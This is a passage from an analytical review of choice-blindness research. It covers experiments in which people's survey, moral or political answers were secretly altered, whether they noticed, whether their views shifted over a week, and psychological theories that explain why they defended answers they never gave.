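A few days before the election, the researchers repeated the experiment online with 498 Americans, 405 of them in the experimental group. The software moved five of each person's answers towards the middle. The instructions then said that the order of questions sometimes influences people, and asked participants to review their answers and confirm or change them. Participants corrected 41% of the altered answers and let the rest stand. This version is closer to a confirmation step than the other election experiments because the instructions openly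 invited people to check their answers.

The researchers suggest several reasons for the higher correction rate online. People readily believe that a website has lost or garbled their answers, but they don't expect answers on paper to change. The online participants also did not have to defend each answer aloud, they took part closer to election day, and the instructions may have made them watch for mistakes. The two versions differed in too many ways to separate these explanations.

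Clinton supporters corrected 2.3 of their five altered answers on average and Trump supporters corrected 2.4, so neither side was noticeably easier to fool. The new moderation did not extend to people's overall judgment of the candidates in either experiment, just as people in Argentina had accepted altered details but kept their overall preference. In New York, the gap between the two candidates' competence ratings was 53 points out of 100 in the experimental group and 48 in the control group. Online, Clinton supporters still favoured Clinton and Trump supporters still favoured Trump.

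McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *I once was blind*, found that reversed answers affected people's later attitudes. In three studies, they reversed people's answers to questions such as whether there is life after death and whether religion is a force for good in the world. A substantial share of participants endorsed and justified the reversed beliefs. Religious attitudes measured afterwards had moved in the direction of the reversal, with an effect size, d, of more than 1. The d statistic is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 1 means that the average person in one group scores higher than about 84% of the other group. By comparison, the means and spreads for voting intentions in Sweden give a d of about 0.7.

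McKay and colleagues also found that religious participants were no less likely than atheists to detect a reversal. This is surprising if religious people have thought more about these questions and care more about the answers, though committed atheists may also care a great deal. The result does not show that the most devout believers are easy to fool, since comparing believers with atheists can hide differences within each group.

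The next table compares the studies. The detection column gives the share of altered answers that participants corrected or asked to change at the time.

| Study | Sample | Alteration | Detection | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues, Sweden | 160 (113 manipulated) | About 7 of 12 answers moved to the other side, by 36 mm on average | 22% of those discussed | Voting intention moved 15.9 mm, against 1.7 mm in the control group |
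| Rieznik and colleagues, Buenos Aires | 56 | Answers reversed until the total favoured the other candidate | 40% | No votes changed |
| Rieznik and colleagues, online | 3,106 | 2 answers set to a mild opposite | 45%, against 7% for unaltered answers | 5% changed vote, against 3.9% in the control group |
| Strandberg and colleagues, New York | 122 (69 manipulated) | About 8.5 of 12 answers moved towards the middle | 12% of those discussed | No effect on competence ratings |
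| Strandberg and colleagues, online | 498 (405 manipulated) | 5 of 12 answers moved towards the middle | 41% | No effect on preference between candidates |
| McKay and colleagues | Three studies with religious and atheist participants | Religious beliefs reversed | Religious participants no less likely to detect than atheists | Religious attitudes moved with the reversal, d > 1 |

The results fit together better if we separate later effects on the subject of the altered answers from later effects on broader preferences. McKay and colleagues measured attitudes on the same subject as the altered answers and found that they shifted. The Argentine and American researchers looked for a change in a broader preference related to the altered answers and found none. In the Swedish study the broader preference did change, but there the experimenter had gone through the implications for the participant's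 vote step by step.

### Whether the new view is still there after a week

Early evidence on lasting effects came from experiments with faces. In his thesis, Strandberg describes a 2014 experiment by Johansson, Hall and colleagues in which participants rated photographs before and after a choice blindness task. They gave much higher ratings to the faces they had wrongly accepted as their choice and became more likely to choose those faces later. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) also studied how false feedback changes preferences, in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*. Strandberg reports that they found a short-term change but no effect a week later.

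Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, ran a longer test with political statements, first on 140 people at Lund University and then on 232 more. Participants used a tablet to rate 12 statements on health care, schools and the environment. The software then showed them four of their answers, after moving two to a random point on the other side of the scale, well short of the extreme. Participants could press a button to change any answer. A few minutes later they filled in a paper questionnaire that mixed some of the same statements with new ones, and they filled it in again after an average of 6.3 days in the first experiment and 6.8 in the second. The researchers revealed the trick only after the second questionnaire.

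Participants corrected 48% of the altered answers in the first experiment and 50% in the second. They had been more confident in the answers they corrected, with an average of 77 out of 100 in the second experiment, compared with 58 for the answers they accepted. In that experiment, confidence predicted correction even after the researchers controlled for how extreme the answer was. The group's 2019 study did not find this relationship, so it is uncertain how well stated confidence predicts whether someone will notice a reversal. Participants who scored higher on a short reasoning test, which rewards questioning one's first answer, also corrected more often, but those who described themselves as politically involved did not.

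The table below shows how many answers had crossed the midpoint of the scale, from agreement to disagreement or the reverse, when participants rated the statements again. Results from the first experiment come before those from the second.

| Type of answer | A few minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Altered and accepted | 73% and 67% | 41% and 47% |
| Altered and corrected | 10% and 6% | 10% and 8% |
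| Unaltered | 11% and 13% | 12% and 17% |

The effect of the false answers weakened over the week, but participants were still about three times as likely to have changed sides on statements where they had accepted a reversal as on unaltered ones. They had seen each false answer once, and the experimenters had not argued for it or reminded them of it. Unaltered answers hardly changed on average, so most participants' views were otherwise stable.

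This makes a second confirmation less useful than it looks. If the hospital volunteer accepts a draft that does not represent her view, and accepts it again when the researchers ask the following week, her second answer may partly result from her first.

*Self-delivered misinformation* (2017) found a similar effect on memory. It combined choice blindness with the misinformation effect, in which misleading information received after an event changes what people remember of it. The misleading information was the participants' own altered answers. When participants had accepted an altered answer, their answer on a later memory questionnaire differed from their original one 70% of the time, compared with 19% for unaltered answers. Nearly all of those changes (68 of the 70 percentage points) were in the direction of the alteration.

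### The artefact in older studies of choice and preference

Psychologists have claimed since the 1950s that choosing something makes people like it more. In Jack Brehm's 1956 experiment, people rated household products, chose between two of them, and then rated the products again. They tended to rate the chosen product higher than before and the rejected one lower. Choosing seemed to have changed their preferences, and the result became standard evidence for cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people adjust their attitudes to reduce the discomfort of inconsistency.

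Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out in 2010 that the same pattern can appear when preferences have not changed. A rating equals a person's true liking plus a random error that differs each time they rate. Suppose a woman gives two films the same first rating of 6, although her true liking is 6.5 for one and 5.5 for the other. When she has to choose, she will probably pick the film she likes more, revealing a preference that her first ratings missed. Her second ratings will be 6.5 and 5.5 on average, because the new errors are as likely to raise them as to lower them. The average gap between the films has grown from 0 to 1, but her liking for each has not changed.

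If a person gives items A and B the same first rating and then chooses A, the expected gap between the second ratings is the expected value of (true liking of A − true liking of B), given that choice. This gap is positive whenever people tend to choose what they like more. Chen and Risen tested this by having some participants give both ratings before they chose. Their choices could not have influenced either rating, but the gap between the chosen and rejected items still grew from the first rating to the second.

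With false feedback, people think they chose the item they rejected. Someone who points to face A and receives face B has revealed a preference for A, so the artefact would make their second ratings favour A. Johansson and colleagues instead found that ratings of B went up. Across all switched trials taken together, the artefact therefore can't have produced the finding.

The problem can return when researchers look only at trials in which participants accepted the switch. Some people point to the wrong face or mark the wrong part of a scale by mistake. They have the best reason to accept a switch, since the false answer may be closer to what they think. When they later give their true view, it looks as if the false feedback changed it. The memory study has the same problem, because someone who was unsure of what she saw is more likely both to miss the alteration and to answer differently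 later.

The software in the 2018 experiments chose at random which of the target statements to alter, so comparing all altered answers, accepted or not, with all unaltered ones avoids the selection problem. Compared this way, the figures that Strandberg and colleagues report imply that altering an answer moved later ratings by 12.8 mm after a few minutes and 4.6 mm after a week in the first experiment, and by 12.1 mm and 7.3 mm in the second.

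These shifts are averages over accepted and corrected answers. If correcting an alteration cancelled its effect, the whole shift came from the accepted half, and dividing by the acceptance rate gives a shift after a week of about 9 mm in the first experiment and 15 mm in the second. Comparing accepted answers with corrected ones, which does not rule out selection, gives 13 mm and 14 mm. The two methods agree well in the second, larger experiment and less well in the first, where the estimates are more uncertain. The selection artefact therefore probably explains little of the lasting effect, though the shift after a week is modest on a 100 mm scale.

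### Whether giving reasons makes the change larger

The 2018 experiments also tested whether confabulation contributes to the change. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to only read each statement aloud and report what their answer meant, such as that they agreed to some extent, and others to also explain their reasons. Strandberg and colleagues estimate from both experiments combined that accepting a reversal moved ratings by 16.6 mm a few minutes later, and that giving reasons added another 9.8 mm. After a week, the shift was about 10 mm for people who had only acknowledged the answer and 20 mm for those who had explained it.

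This comparison also uses only accepted answers, so it can go wrong in the way just described. People who gave reasons corrected 53% of the alterations in the first experiment and 56% in the second, compared with 44% and 46% for people who did not. The difference was not statistically reliable in either experiment. But if explaining an answer helps some people notice that it was altered, those who still accept it will tend to be people whose original views were weakest, and they might have moved further than average even without giving reasons.

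In each experiment, giving reasons added only about 3 mm to the shift across all altered answers, accepted or not. The margin of error was about as large, so the data are consistent with either a real effect or none. The evidence that false feedback can change a view for a week is therefore stronger than the evidence that defending the view strengthens the change.

Participants in the second experiment spoke for an average of 93 seconds, and those who argued longer for a false answer did not move further than those who argued briefly. But among people who corrected an answer, those who had spent longer on it moved more towards the false position. The researchers report that these people often began to argue for the altered answer before changing course. Some of them may have taken longer because they were unsure to begin with. But if arguing itself moved them, then a participant who rejects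 a false statement of her view may still leave with a slightly different opinion.

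## Whether participants noticed the change and said nothing

The acceptance rates in all these experiments may include many participants who noticed the change and kept quiet (covert detection). If so, choice blindness is more a reluctance to correct the researcher than a failure of self-knowledge. The hospital volunteer could then have said "yes" while knowing that she disagreed.

### The objection and the first reply

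In their *Commentary on 'How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know'* (2006), Moore and Haggard suggested that participants might suspect a mismatch between what they had chosen and what they received, but be unwilling to admit it to the experimenter. They thought that people generally know what they have done, even when they are confused about why. As evidence, they cited a procedure before brain surgery in which doctors electrically stimulated a brain area involved in movement. At low currents, patients felt an urge to make a particular movement, and at higher currents they made it. If people only worked out their intentions after acting, the patients should not have felt the urge first.

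Moore and Haggard proposed two ways to test whether participants had noticed the change and kept quiet. Researchers could ask people to justify more important choices, as the moral survey later did, or give them independent evidence that their choices sometimes go wrong.

Johansson and colleagues replied that they had by then tested close to 500 people, many of whom were "utterly surprised" to learn in the debriefing that their choices had been manipulated. They also cited the 84% of unsuspecting participants in the 2005 faces experiment who said they would have noticed a switch. They found it "very odd" that such people might have noticed and said nothing.

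The researchers also denied that the effect depended on an artificial task. In a supermarket, they had asked shoppers to choose between two jams and between two teas, then secretly swapped the contents before the shoppers tasted or smelled their choice again. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the jams were spicy cinnamon apple and bitter grapefruit, they noticed no more than a fifth at the time.

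The surprise is reasonable evidence against widespread covert detection, although the researchers reported it as an impression, not a measurement. The 84% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The question gave silent participants a chance to admit they had noticed a switch, but those who had noticed could also truthfully say that they would notice one.

Results from Singapore also suggest that participants can notice switches without saying so. Taya and colleagues ran a computer version with 32 participants, who detected only 16.9% of the 160 manipulated trials as they happened. Twelve people (37.5%) detected at least one. When the researchers then asked whether there had been any problems with the task, another 12 people mentioned the switches before being told about the manipulation. These 12 may not have noticed all five of their switches, but they were not completely blind to them,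 as they had seemed to be during the task.

### A direct test of covert detection

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi et al., 2025) reports two experiments at the University of Tübingen designed to detect participants who notice the change and say nothing. They combined a computer version of the faces experiment with a memory test, a questionnaire about keeping quiet, and an eye-tracker that measured participants' pupils.

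In the first experiment, 41 people saw 30 pairs of colour photographs and chose the one in each pair that they thought had scored higher for beauty in a photography competition. On 14 trials, they then only looked at the photograph they had chosen. On the other 16, the computer showed a photograph for five seconds and the participant explained aloud why they had chosen it. On eight of those 16 trials, it was the photograph they had rejected. The researchers did not warn participants that they might be shown the wrong photograph.

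After the last trial, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything special about the experiment. They then revealed the manipulation and asked participants to mark the manipulated pairs on a sheet showing all 30 pairs in a new order. The second experiment, with 23 people, followed the same plan but used greyscale photographs of women's faces, as in the 2005 experiment.

| | Colour photographs | Faces |
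|---|---|---|
| Participants | 41 | 23 |
| Manipulated trials | 328 | 184 |
| Reported at the time | 56.4% | 59.8% |
| Marked on the sheet afterwards | 84.45% | 43.5% |
| Either | 92.1% | 71.7% |
| Neither | 7.0% | 26.1% |
| Marked afterwards, among those not reported at the time | 83.3% (115 of 138) | 29.4% (20 of 68) |

The researchers left out a handful of ambiguous trials, which is why some of the columns do not add up exactly.

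Guessing can't explain the results for colour photographs. Participants marked about 7.5 pairs each and found 6.8 of the eight manipulated pairs on average. Anyone who marked that many at random would have found an average of two.

Eight of the 41 people reported every switch at the time, 23 reported some and ten reported none. The ten silent participants later marked 6.7 of their eight switched pairs on average, about as many as everyone else. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment. Eight said they had come up with reasons for choosing the photograph on the screen. One was visibly surprised by the first two switches and then started explaining choices they had not made.

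Participants who reported only some switches usually said they had kept quiet earlier because they thought they had pressed the wrong key or the experiment had a fault. At the sixth switch, one participant told the experimenter that they had sometimes thought they had chosen the other picture but hadn't been sure, and that this time they were very sure. Reports became more common with each switch, and more common for choices participants had felt confident about. Only ten people reported the first switch when it happened, although 31 marked it afterwards.

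Grassi and colleagues conclude that up to 80% of the participants showed covert detection. This figure is the 33 people who left at least one of their eight switches unreported, so it includes anyone who reported only seven. It is an upper limit on how many people ever noticed a switch and kept quiet, and it gives little information about how often they did.

The researchers also told about half of the participants that correct choices would improve their chances of winning a 50-euro voucher. This had no clear effect on whether participants reported the change. But the estimate was very uncertain, and both groups had rated themselves as highly motivated, so the experiment does not rule out an effect of stakes.

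### What the pupils showed

Pupils widen with arousal and surprise, so their size may show that a participant has noticed a wrong photograph even if the participant says nothing. The eye-tracker recorded pupil size while participants looked at the photograph and before they explained their choice. Light also changes pupil size, so the researchers matched the brightness and contrast of the images in the first experiment. In the second, they matched brightness, but a small difference in contrast remained.

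The researchers expected participants' pupils to widen when they noticed a switch and to stay at their ordinary size when they missed it. Pupil sizes roughly followed this pattern for the colour photographs, in the 35 people with usable recordings. Compared with unaltered trials, pupils were larger by 0.65 on a standardised scale when participants reported the switch at the time, and by 0.53 when they only marked it afterwards. For switches that participants never reported or marked, the difference was 0.25, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

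Grassi and colleagues also used pupil size to classify individual trials. They correctly told manipulated trials from unaltered ones 65.5% of the time, compared with about 51% for always guessing the more common type. But they could not tell which manipulated trials a participant would report. This fits the idea that people who spoke up and people who kept quiet were often equally surprised.

With faces, pupils were again larger on manipulated trials, but this was also true of switches that participants had neither reported nor marked, with a difference of 0.53. If larger pupils mean that someone noticed, participants must have noticed some of these switches and forgotten them within minutes. That is possible, since people are bad at remembering unfamiliar faces. Participants marked only 52.7% of the face switches they had reported aloud, compared with 86.5% for the colour photographs.

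### Whether the evidence is conclusive

Grassi and colleagues call their evidence of covert detection "conclusive", which is justified if they are claiming only that covert detection happens. In the first experiment, 30 of the 41 participants volunteered that the computer had shown them photographs they had not chosen, before the researchers had revealed anything. At least three of the ten silent participants were among them. As many as nine of the ten may have noticed, because seven people left no recorded answer and only one silent participant said nothing about the switches when asked.

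It is much less certain how often participants notice a switch and say nothing. The researchers estimate that 65.5% of all unreported switches were covert detections, but this combines 83% for the colour photographs with 29% for the faces. The pooled figure depends on how many people they tested with each, so it is not a general rate.

Both percentages also depend on a memory test that participants took after learning about the manipulation. Someone might remember choosing a harbour and explaining why they liked a mountain, but have realised that something was wrong only when the researchers revealed the trick. The test would record this as covert detection. Someone who noticed the fourth switch might also have worked out the first three in hindsight. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that memory and later inference can affect these answers.

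Forgetting has the opposite effect, and the figures allow a rough correction for it. Let *h* be the share of openly reported switches that participants later marked, *f* the share of unaltered pairs they marked by mistake, and *p* the share of unreported switches they marked. If participants remember silently noticed switches as well as reported ones, and mark missed switches only as often as unaltered pairs, then the share of unreported switches they silently noticed is (*p* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*).

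For the colour photographs this gives (0.833 − 0.033) / (0.865 − 0.033), or about 96%, and for the faces (0.294 − 0.087) / (0.527 − 0.087), or about 47%. These estimates are too high if participants worked out some switches only after the debriefing, and too low if speaking up helped them remember. Even so, the faces version probably contained a substantial number of both covert detections and real misses.

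The pupil data are inconclusive. In the first experiment, the recordings for never-reported switches came from only 16 trials by 11 people, too few to show whether those trials resembled noticed switches or unaltered photographs. The comparison is also confounded, because every manipulated trial showed a photograph that the participant had rejected, while every unaltered trial showed one that they had preferred. Some of the difference in pupil size might come from looking at a less attractive picture, or one that they had studied less, whether or not they realised it was the wrong one.

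Wider pupils can also be interpreted in more than one way. In an earlier study, Pärnamets and colleagues (2023) also found larger pupils on manipulated trials that participants accepted, though the increase was greater on trials they detected. Pärnamets and colleagues attributed the increase to extra mental effort by people who were unaware of the manipulation. Grassi and colleagues object that this study had no memory test, so its accepted trials probably included some that participants had noticed. This is a fair criticism, but it doesn't show that participants had noticed all of them. The drop in confidence among the Argentine voters who accepted altered answers is ambiguous in the same way.

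Some people do seem to miss the switch. An online experiment in work related to Vogel's thesis, *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, explicitly instructed participants to detect false feedback, but they still accepted some choices they had not made. Embarrassment or uncertainty about the rules cannot easily explain why they didn't report these switches, because reporting them was the task.

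A similar dispute exists about inattentional blindness, in which people concentrating on one thing fail to report something else in plain view. Nartker and colleagues (2025) found that observers in these experiments are biased towards saying they noticed nothing, and that they retain some sensitivity to what they fail to report. Researchers therefore can't take a "no" at face value there either. A person may have a faint impression that something was wrong without being confident enough to say so, and a yes-or-no count will include that person only as having noticed or not.

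Researchers have kept using the older description of choice blindness since *Restoring sight in choice blindness* appeared in December 2025. *Choice Blindness in a Military Setting* (2026), for example, defines it as a failure to detect that someone has changed an option one chose.

### How much the experimenter's apparent competence matters

In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) came close to running Moore and Haggard's second test. They wanted to know whether people would report more switches if they had reason to think the researchers made mistakes.

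In their first experiment, 77 students chose between faces on a computer and then justified each choice by clicking one of seven buttons. Six buttons named features such as the eyes or mouth, and the seventh read "I chose the other card". The researchers manipulated the seventh, tenth and fourteenth trials. Two of the three groups saw a fake Windows error message after the eighth trial. These participants went for help and met an actor playing a researcher, who either confidently fixed the problem or said he lacked the skills to fix it. The control group saw no error.

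In a second experiment with 41 students, the actor posed as another participant in the waiting room and either praised or disparaged the laboratory. This experiment had no error message. The table gives the share of participants who clicked the seventh button on each manipulated trial.

| Experiment and group | Trial 7 | Trial 10 | Trial 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error message, competent researcher | 15% | 11% | 15% |
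| Error message, incompetent researcher | 11% | 44% | 30% |
| No error message | 13% | 13% | 29% |
| Waiting room, laboratory praised | 0% | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Waiting room, laboratory disparaged | 25% | 20% | 15% |

In the first experiment, the groups were alike until the error message. Right after it, participants who had met the incompetent researcher reported about four times as many switches as those who had met the competent one. In the second experiment, the groups differed clearly only on the first switch. The effect faded quickly in both experiments, and the samples were small.

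Marchant and colleagues then tested 442 people online, varying only whether the welcome message made the research team seem experienced. Participants who read the less reassuring message reported more switches on the first manipulated trial, but not on the later two. The evidence for the first-trial difference was modest (p = 0.037 on a one-sided test).

The people who met the incompetent researcher had seen the same faces for the same two seconds as everyone else, so at least some people in the other groups must have had enough information to report the switch but did not. Marchant and colleagues suggest that a switch produces a noisy error signal, that people report it only if it passes a threshold, and that evidence of the researchers making mistakes lowers this threshold. In the second and third experiments, the participants with less reason to trust the researchers also made slightly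 more false reports on unaltered trials (2.9% against 0.4%, and 3.9% against 2.4%), as we would expect if their threshold were lower.

This account makes the distinction between noticing the change and missing it less sharp. A participant who feels that a face looks slightly wrong has to decide whether the computer or their own memory is at fault. Most people have good reason to blame their memory, because laboratory software rarely swaps their answers. The participant in Tübingen who waited until the sixth switch to say they were sure seems to have gone through this process.

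The seventh button also makes reluctance to complain less plausible as the main explanation. Clicking it to report a switch took no more effort than clicking "Eyes" and didn't require contradicting anyone to their face. Yet participants reported only about one switch in five overall in the first experiment and 14% in the second. The researchers did not explain what the button was for, so some participants may have ignored it. But if most people had noticed the switches and kept quiet to avoid an awkward conversation, more of them should have used it.

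A warning alone may not make people more likely to detect a change. Marchant and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, who told some eyewitnesses in advance that errors might occur when the researchers showed them their identification of a suspect. The warned eyewitnesses detected a false identification sooner, but were not significantly more likely to detect it.

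### Compliance, social desirability and personal relevance

If participants notice a switch but keep quiet to please the researcher, people who generally like to please others should accept more switches. Researchers have tested this with questionnaires on compliance, the tendency to go along with requests, and social desirability, the tendency to present oneself favourably. Marchant and colleagues, citing four studies, write that these traits have "consistently failed" to explain choice blindness. Grassi and colleagues, drawing on a partly different set of studies, describe the results as mixed.

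Even consistent null results from questionnaires would not rule out social pressure, because questionnaires measure how people behave in general. Marchant and colleagues changed detection by altering a single encounter, and even an assertive person may assume that a competent-looking researcher has the right card. The questionnaire studies do count against the idea that only unusually compliant people accept false answers. If that idea were true, the effect would be less of a concern for most uses of confirmation.

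The evidence on personal relevance is also mixed. Sauerland and colleagues found that telling students their headmaster would act on their preferences made almost no difference. But Grassi and colleagues cite an experiment in which children choosing between familiar chocolate brands caught about 85% of the switches. They also cite one in which people detected almost all changes to their answers about their own rule-breaking, such as cheating in an exam.

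People may do well on questions like these because they have something definite to check the answer against. They know which chocolate they like from eating it many times, and whether they cheated is a fact about their past. Most people have nothing similar to check their view on state surveillance against, however important the subject is. Familiarity may therefore protect people from choice blindness more than importance does.

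### What carries over to the moral survey

Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not fully apply to experiments that used physical tricks, including the 2012 moral survey. Their own participants could blame the keyboard or assume that the computer was meant to show wrong pictures. The people surveyed in the park in 2012 saw their own handwritten ratings next to printed statements, so anyone who remembered answering differently had strong evidence that their memory was wrong.

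Grassi and colleagues describe such a person as persuaded by the evidence rather than blind to their choice. That reasonably describes how the error arises, but the person still leaves the conversation having accepted a position they did not state, because they trusted the record over their own recollection. A draft backed by a researcher's authority could have the same effect in a confirmation step.

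The number of switches matters too. Participants in Tübingen had to explain 16 photographs, half of them wrong, so they could reasonably conclude that the switches were part of the experiment. The people in the park discussed only three answers, which gave them little time to see a pattern even though two were reversed. The 24% of Tübingen participants who reported the first switch are a better comparison for a single altered answer than the 56% average over all eight.

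In debriefings after the 2012 survey, the researchers classed only 4.4% of the manipulated trials as retrospective detections. If people had silently noticed most of the reversals they accepted, many would probably have said so, as the Tübingen students did. It may have been harder to admit in the park, though, because it meant admitting that they had argued to a stranger for a moral view they reject, whereas the students had only praised a photograph.

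In the Tübingen study, eight of the ten participants who noticed the change but said nothing still gave reasons for choices they knew they had not made. Participants in the moral survey who argued clearly for the reversed position must have understood the new wording, but their arguments do not prove that they missed the reversal. If some of them noticed it and argued anyway, their arguments were a performance rather than confabulation, which has to be sincere.

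Participants noticing the change and saying nothing is less likely to be the main explanation when the altered answers are moral or political. In the 2018 experiments by Strandberg and colleagues, participants' ratings were still closer to the false answer a week later. People who had only played along would have had no reason to keep doing so on a new questionnaire. Grassi and colleagues suggest that such shifts come from people changing their minds and forgetting their original answers. That would explain the result without blindness, but it would still mean the false answer affected what people thought.

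Some participants in the moral survey therefore probably noticed the change and said nothing, but nobody has measured how many. To find out, researchers would need to reverse a single moral answer, make it as easy to object as to agree, and, before revealing the reversal, ask participants what they had noticed.

### Silence without agreement

The dispute about noticing matters less to someone who wants to know what people value than to a psychologist studying introspection. Suppose the volunteer says "yes" to a draft that misstates her view. She could give that same answer in three different cases. She may have missed the error and approved a position that she mistook for her own. She may have noticed it but assumed that the researchers had their reasons, and so approved a position that she knows is not hers. Or she may have noticed the difference and decided that she preferred the new version,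 in which case she does agree with it.

What people say can sometimes separate these cases. In *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, McLaughlin and Somerville (2013) analysed the responses of people who had not detected a change to their choices about investments and pensions. Only 20% of the responses implied a significant change of preference, while 62% kept to the original one. So most of the people who failed to object had not come to prefer the switched option.

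In the Tübingen experiment with colour photographs, ten people said nothing about 80 wrong choices but later picked out 67 of them. A researcher who counted only objections would have recorded all 80 as choices the participants stood by.

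## Why people defend a view they did not state, and whether it becomes theirs

Some participants in choice blindness experiments know that they are defending an answer they did not give. Those who miss the change are harder to explain. Many participants in the 2012 moral survey argued clearly against their original answers, and it is unlikely that most of them were pretending. Psychologists have several theories that could explain this, which differ about what a person draws on when she finds an unfamiliar answer beside her own handwriting, and so about whether her arguments reveal what she thinks.

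### Inferring an attitude, adjusting it or building it

According to Daryl Bem's self-perception theory (1972), people partly learn their own attitudes as an outsider would, by looking at what they have done. They rely on this most when they have no strong feeling to go by. Someone who sees her own rating of 8 next to "surveillance ought to be permitted" concludes that she must favour surveillance, and gives the reasons a supporter would give.

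If Bem is right, people with the weakest convictions should accept reversals most often, and in the moral survey people did miss more reversals of moderate answers than of extreme ones. The false record alone should also be enough to shift someone's attitude, and in the 2018 political experiments it seems to have done so for people who gave no reasons.

Leon Festinger (1957) would explain such a shift by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of inconsistency. In a test of this idea, he and James Carlsmith (1959) paid students either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that a tedious task had been enjoyable. The students paid $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. Festinger argued that $1 was too little to justify lying, so these students eased their discomfort by deciding that they had liked the task. Bem argued that an observer would believe someone who praised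 a task for only $1, and that the students drew the same conclusion about themselves.

Cognitive dissonance is an awkward explanation for choice blindness, because people have to notice a conflict before it can bother them, and someone who misses the reversal thinks she is agreeing with herself. The theory fits better for participants who sensed that something was wrong, and it predicts that they should show some unease. The evidence for this is mixed. Argentine voters were slightly less confident in altered answers they had accepted, but Hall and colleagues report that shoppers who missed a swap of jam or tea were no less confident in their choice. Hall and colleagues also suggest that choice blindness could help settle the dispute between Bem and Festinger, since it lets researchers vary the evidence people have about their own attitudes.

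The decision researcher Paul Slovic argued that people often form a preference while answering a question, rather than report one they already had. In experiments he ran with Sarah Lichtenstein, people often chose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but then put a higher price on the bet they had turned down.

On this account, a participant in the moral survey built one answer when she marked the scale and another when she defended the reversed statement, and neither would be her "true" attitude. But people must build their answers from something fairly stable, because unaltered answers in the 2018 experiments hardly changed on average over a week. Hall and colleagues similarly argue that whether people store an attitude or create it on the spot implies little about how stable it is. Someone who works out her view of surveillance afresh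 each time may keep reaching the same view.

### Whether the reversed statement should have felt wrong

Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist model (2001) holds that moral judgments usually come from a quick intuitive reaction, and that people find reasons for them afterwards. In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) describes Haidt's best-known demonstration, in which participants read a story about incest that he had written so that no harm could follow. Most judged the incest wrong but struggled to explain why, and some mentioned harms that the story had ruled out. Haidt called this "moral dumbfounding". Bortolotti grants that dumbfounding may not always show that the reasons came after the judgment, since someone can hold a rule against incest that she thinks needs no further justification.

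The moral survey seems to fit Haidt's claim that moral reasoning usually comes after the judgment, but Hall and colleagues think it counts against his claim that intuition produces the judgment. They argue that if a woman opposes surveillance because of a gut feeling, she should have that feeling again when she reads aloud, a few minutes later, that surveillance ought to be permitted. Since participants often accepted the reversed statement, Hall and colleagues conclude that deliberation and argument matter more in moral judgment than intuition theories allow.

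A defender of Haidt could reply that the reversed statement produced a new intuition. Protecting people's personal integrity and promoting their welfare both sound good, so whichever one the page puts first may feel right. On this view, intuitions still drive judgment, but people don't have one settled intuition per issue. The defender could also say that strong intuitions did alert people to the reversal, since they corrected extreme answers more often, though far from always. Finally, some participants may have felt that the statement was wrong but trusted the page over the feeling.

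Hall and colleagues have a good argument against the claim that most people have firm intuitions about most public issues and can feel when a statement violates them. Their positive conclusion is less secure, because participants in the survey gave their arguments after accepting the reversed answer. The arguments may have justified that answer without producing it.

*Is the Emotional Dog Blind to Its Choices?* tested whether timing could reconcile the two findings. Participants judged whether various behaviours were wrong, then reread some of the descriptions and saw the opposite of their own answer. Half saw this false answer while rereading the description, and half saw it only afterwards.

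The researchers expected people who read the description first to reject the false answer more often, because they would have their intuition before the false answer appeared and would find it harder to reconcile the two. But the two groups did not differ. This counts against the idea that people accept false answers only because the answer reaches them before their intuition does. Participants may still have had an intuition. Both groups might have had one almost as soon as they began reading, or both might have trusted the record over their intuition.

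### People judging their own arguments as someone else's

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber (2011) proposed that the main function of reasoning is to persuade other people and to judge their attempts at persuasion. According to their argumentative theory, people produce arguments for their own side without checking them very hard, but scrutinise arguments from people who disagree with them. Checking their own arguments less saves effort in conversation, because the other person will point out the flaws.

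This would explain why people defended the reversed answers so easily. The page presented the position as theirs, so they looked for support and stopped when they found something plausible. Nobody argued back, which would normally help expose a weak argument. Hall and colleagues remark that participants unwittingly used their powers of persuasion on themselves, and mention earlier research in which people changed their attitudes after knowingly playing a role or considering the opposite view.

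In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2015), Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier tested the theory by reversing the usual trick. They gave 237 Americans recruited online five short logic problems, each with one unstated premise. Participants chose one of five answers to each problem and wrote an argument for it. They then saw each problem again, with their own earlier answer alongside an answer and argument supposedly from another participant, and could change their answer.

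On the fourth problem, the researchers secretly presented the participant's own answer and argument as the other person's, and attributed a different answer to the participant. The substituted answer was correct if the participant had originally been wrong, and the most common wrong answer if they had been right.

In a second experiment, 174 people first gave a quick, intuitive answer to each problem. They then wrote an argument for it and could change their answer before going on to the same final stage. The table shows the results for the swapped problem. The last three rows cover only people who said in the debriefing that they had not noticed the swap.

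| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had noticed the swap | 53% | 46% |
| Could identify the swapped problem, among those who said they had noticed | 32% | 40% |
| Rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when their original answer was wrong | 66% | 69% |
| Rejected it when their original answer was right | 41% | 43% |

People were much less critical while writing the arguments. In the second experiment, they kept their quick answer 141 times out of 164, and they dropped wrong answers about as rarely as right ones (17% and 13%). In their discussion, Trouche and colleagues give 5% for wrong answers without explaining the difference, but neither figure is evidence that people were catching their mistakes. Of the 86 people who later missed the swap, 19 changed their answer to the key problem while justifying it. When they saw their own argument presented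 as someone else's, 50 of the 86 rejected it.

The overall rejection rate is weaker evidence than the gap between right and wrong answers. To reject the argument, a participant only had to keep the answer shown as theirs. Some of the 56% and 58% may therefore reflect ordinary choice blindness, in which people stand by whatever answer is attributed to them. That would not explain the gap, because people who did this would have done so equally often whether the answer was right or wrong.

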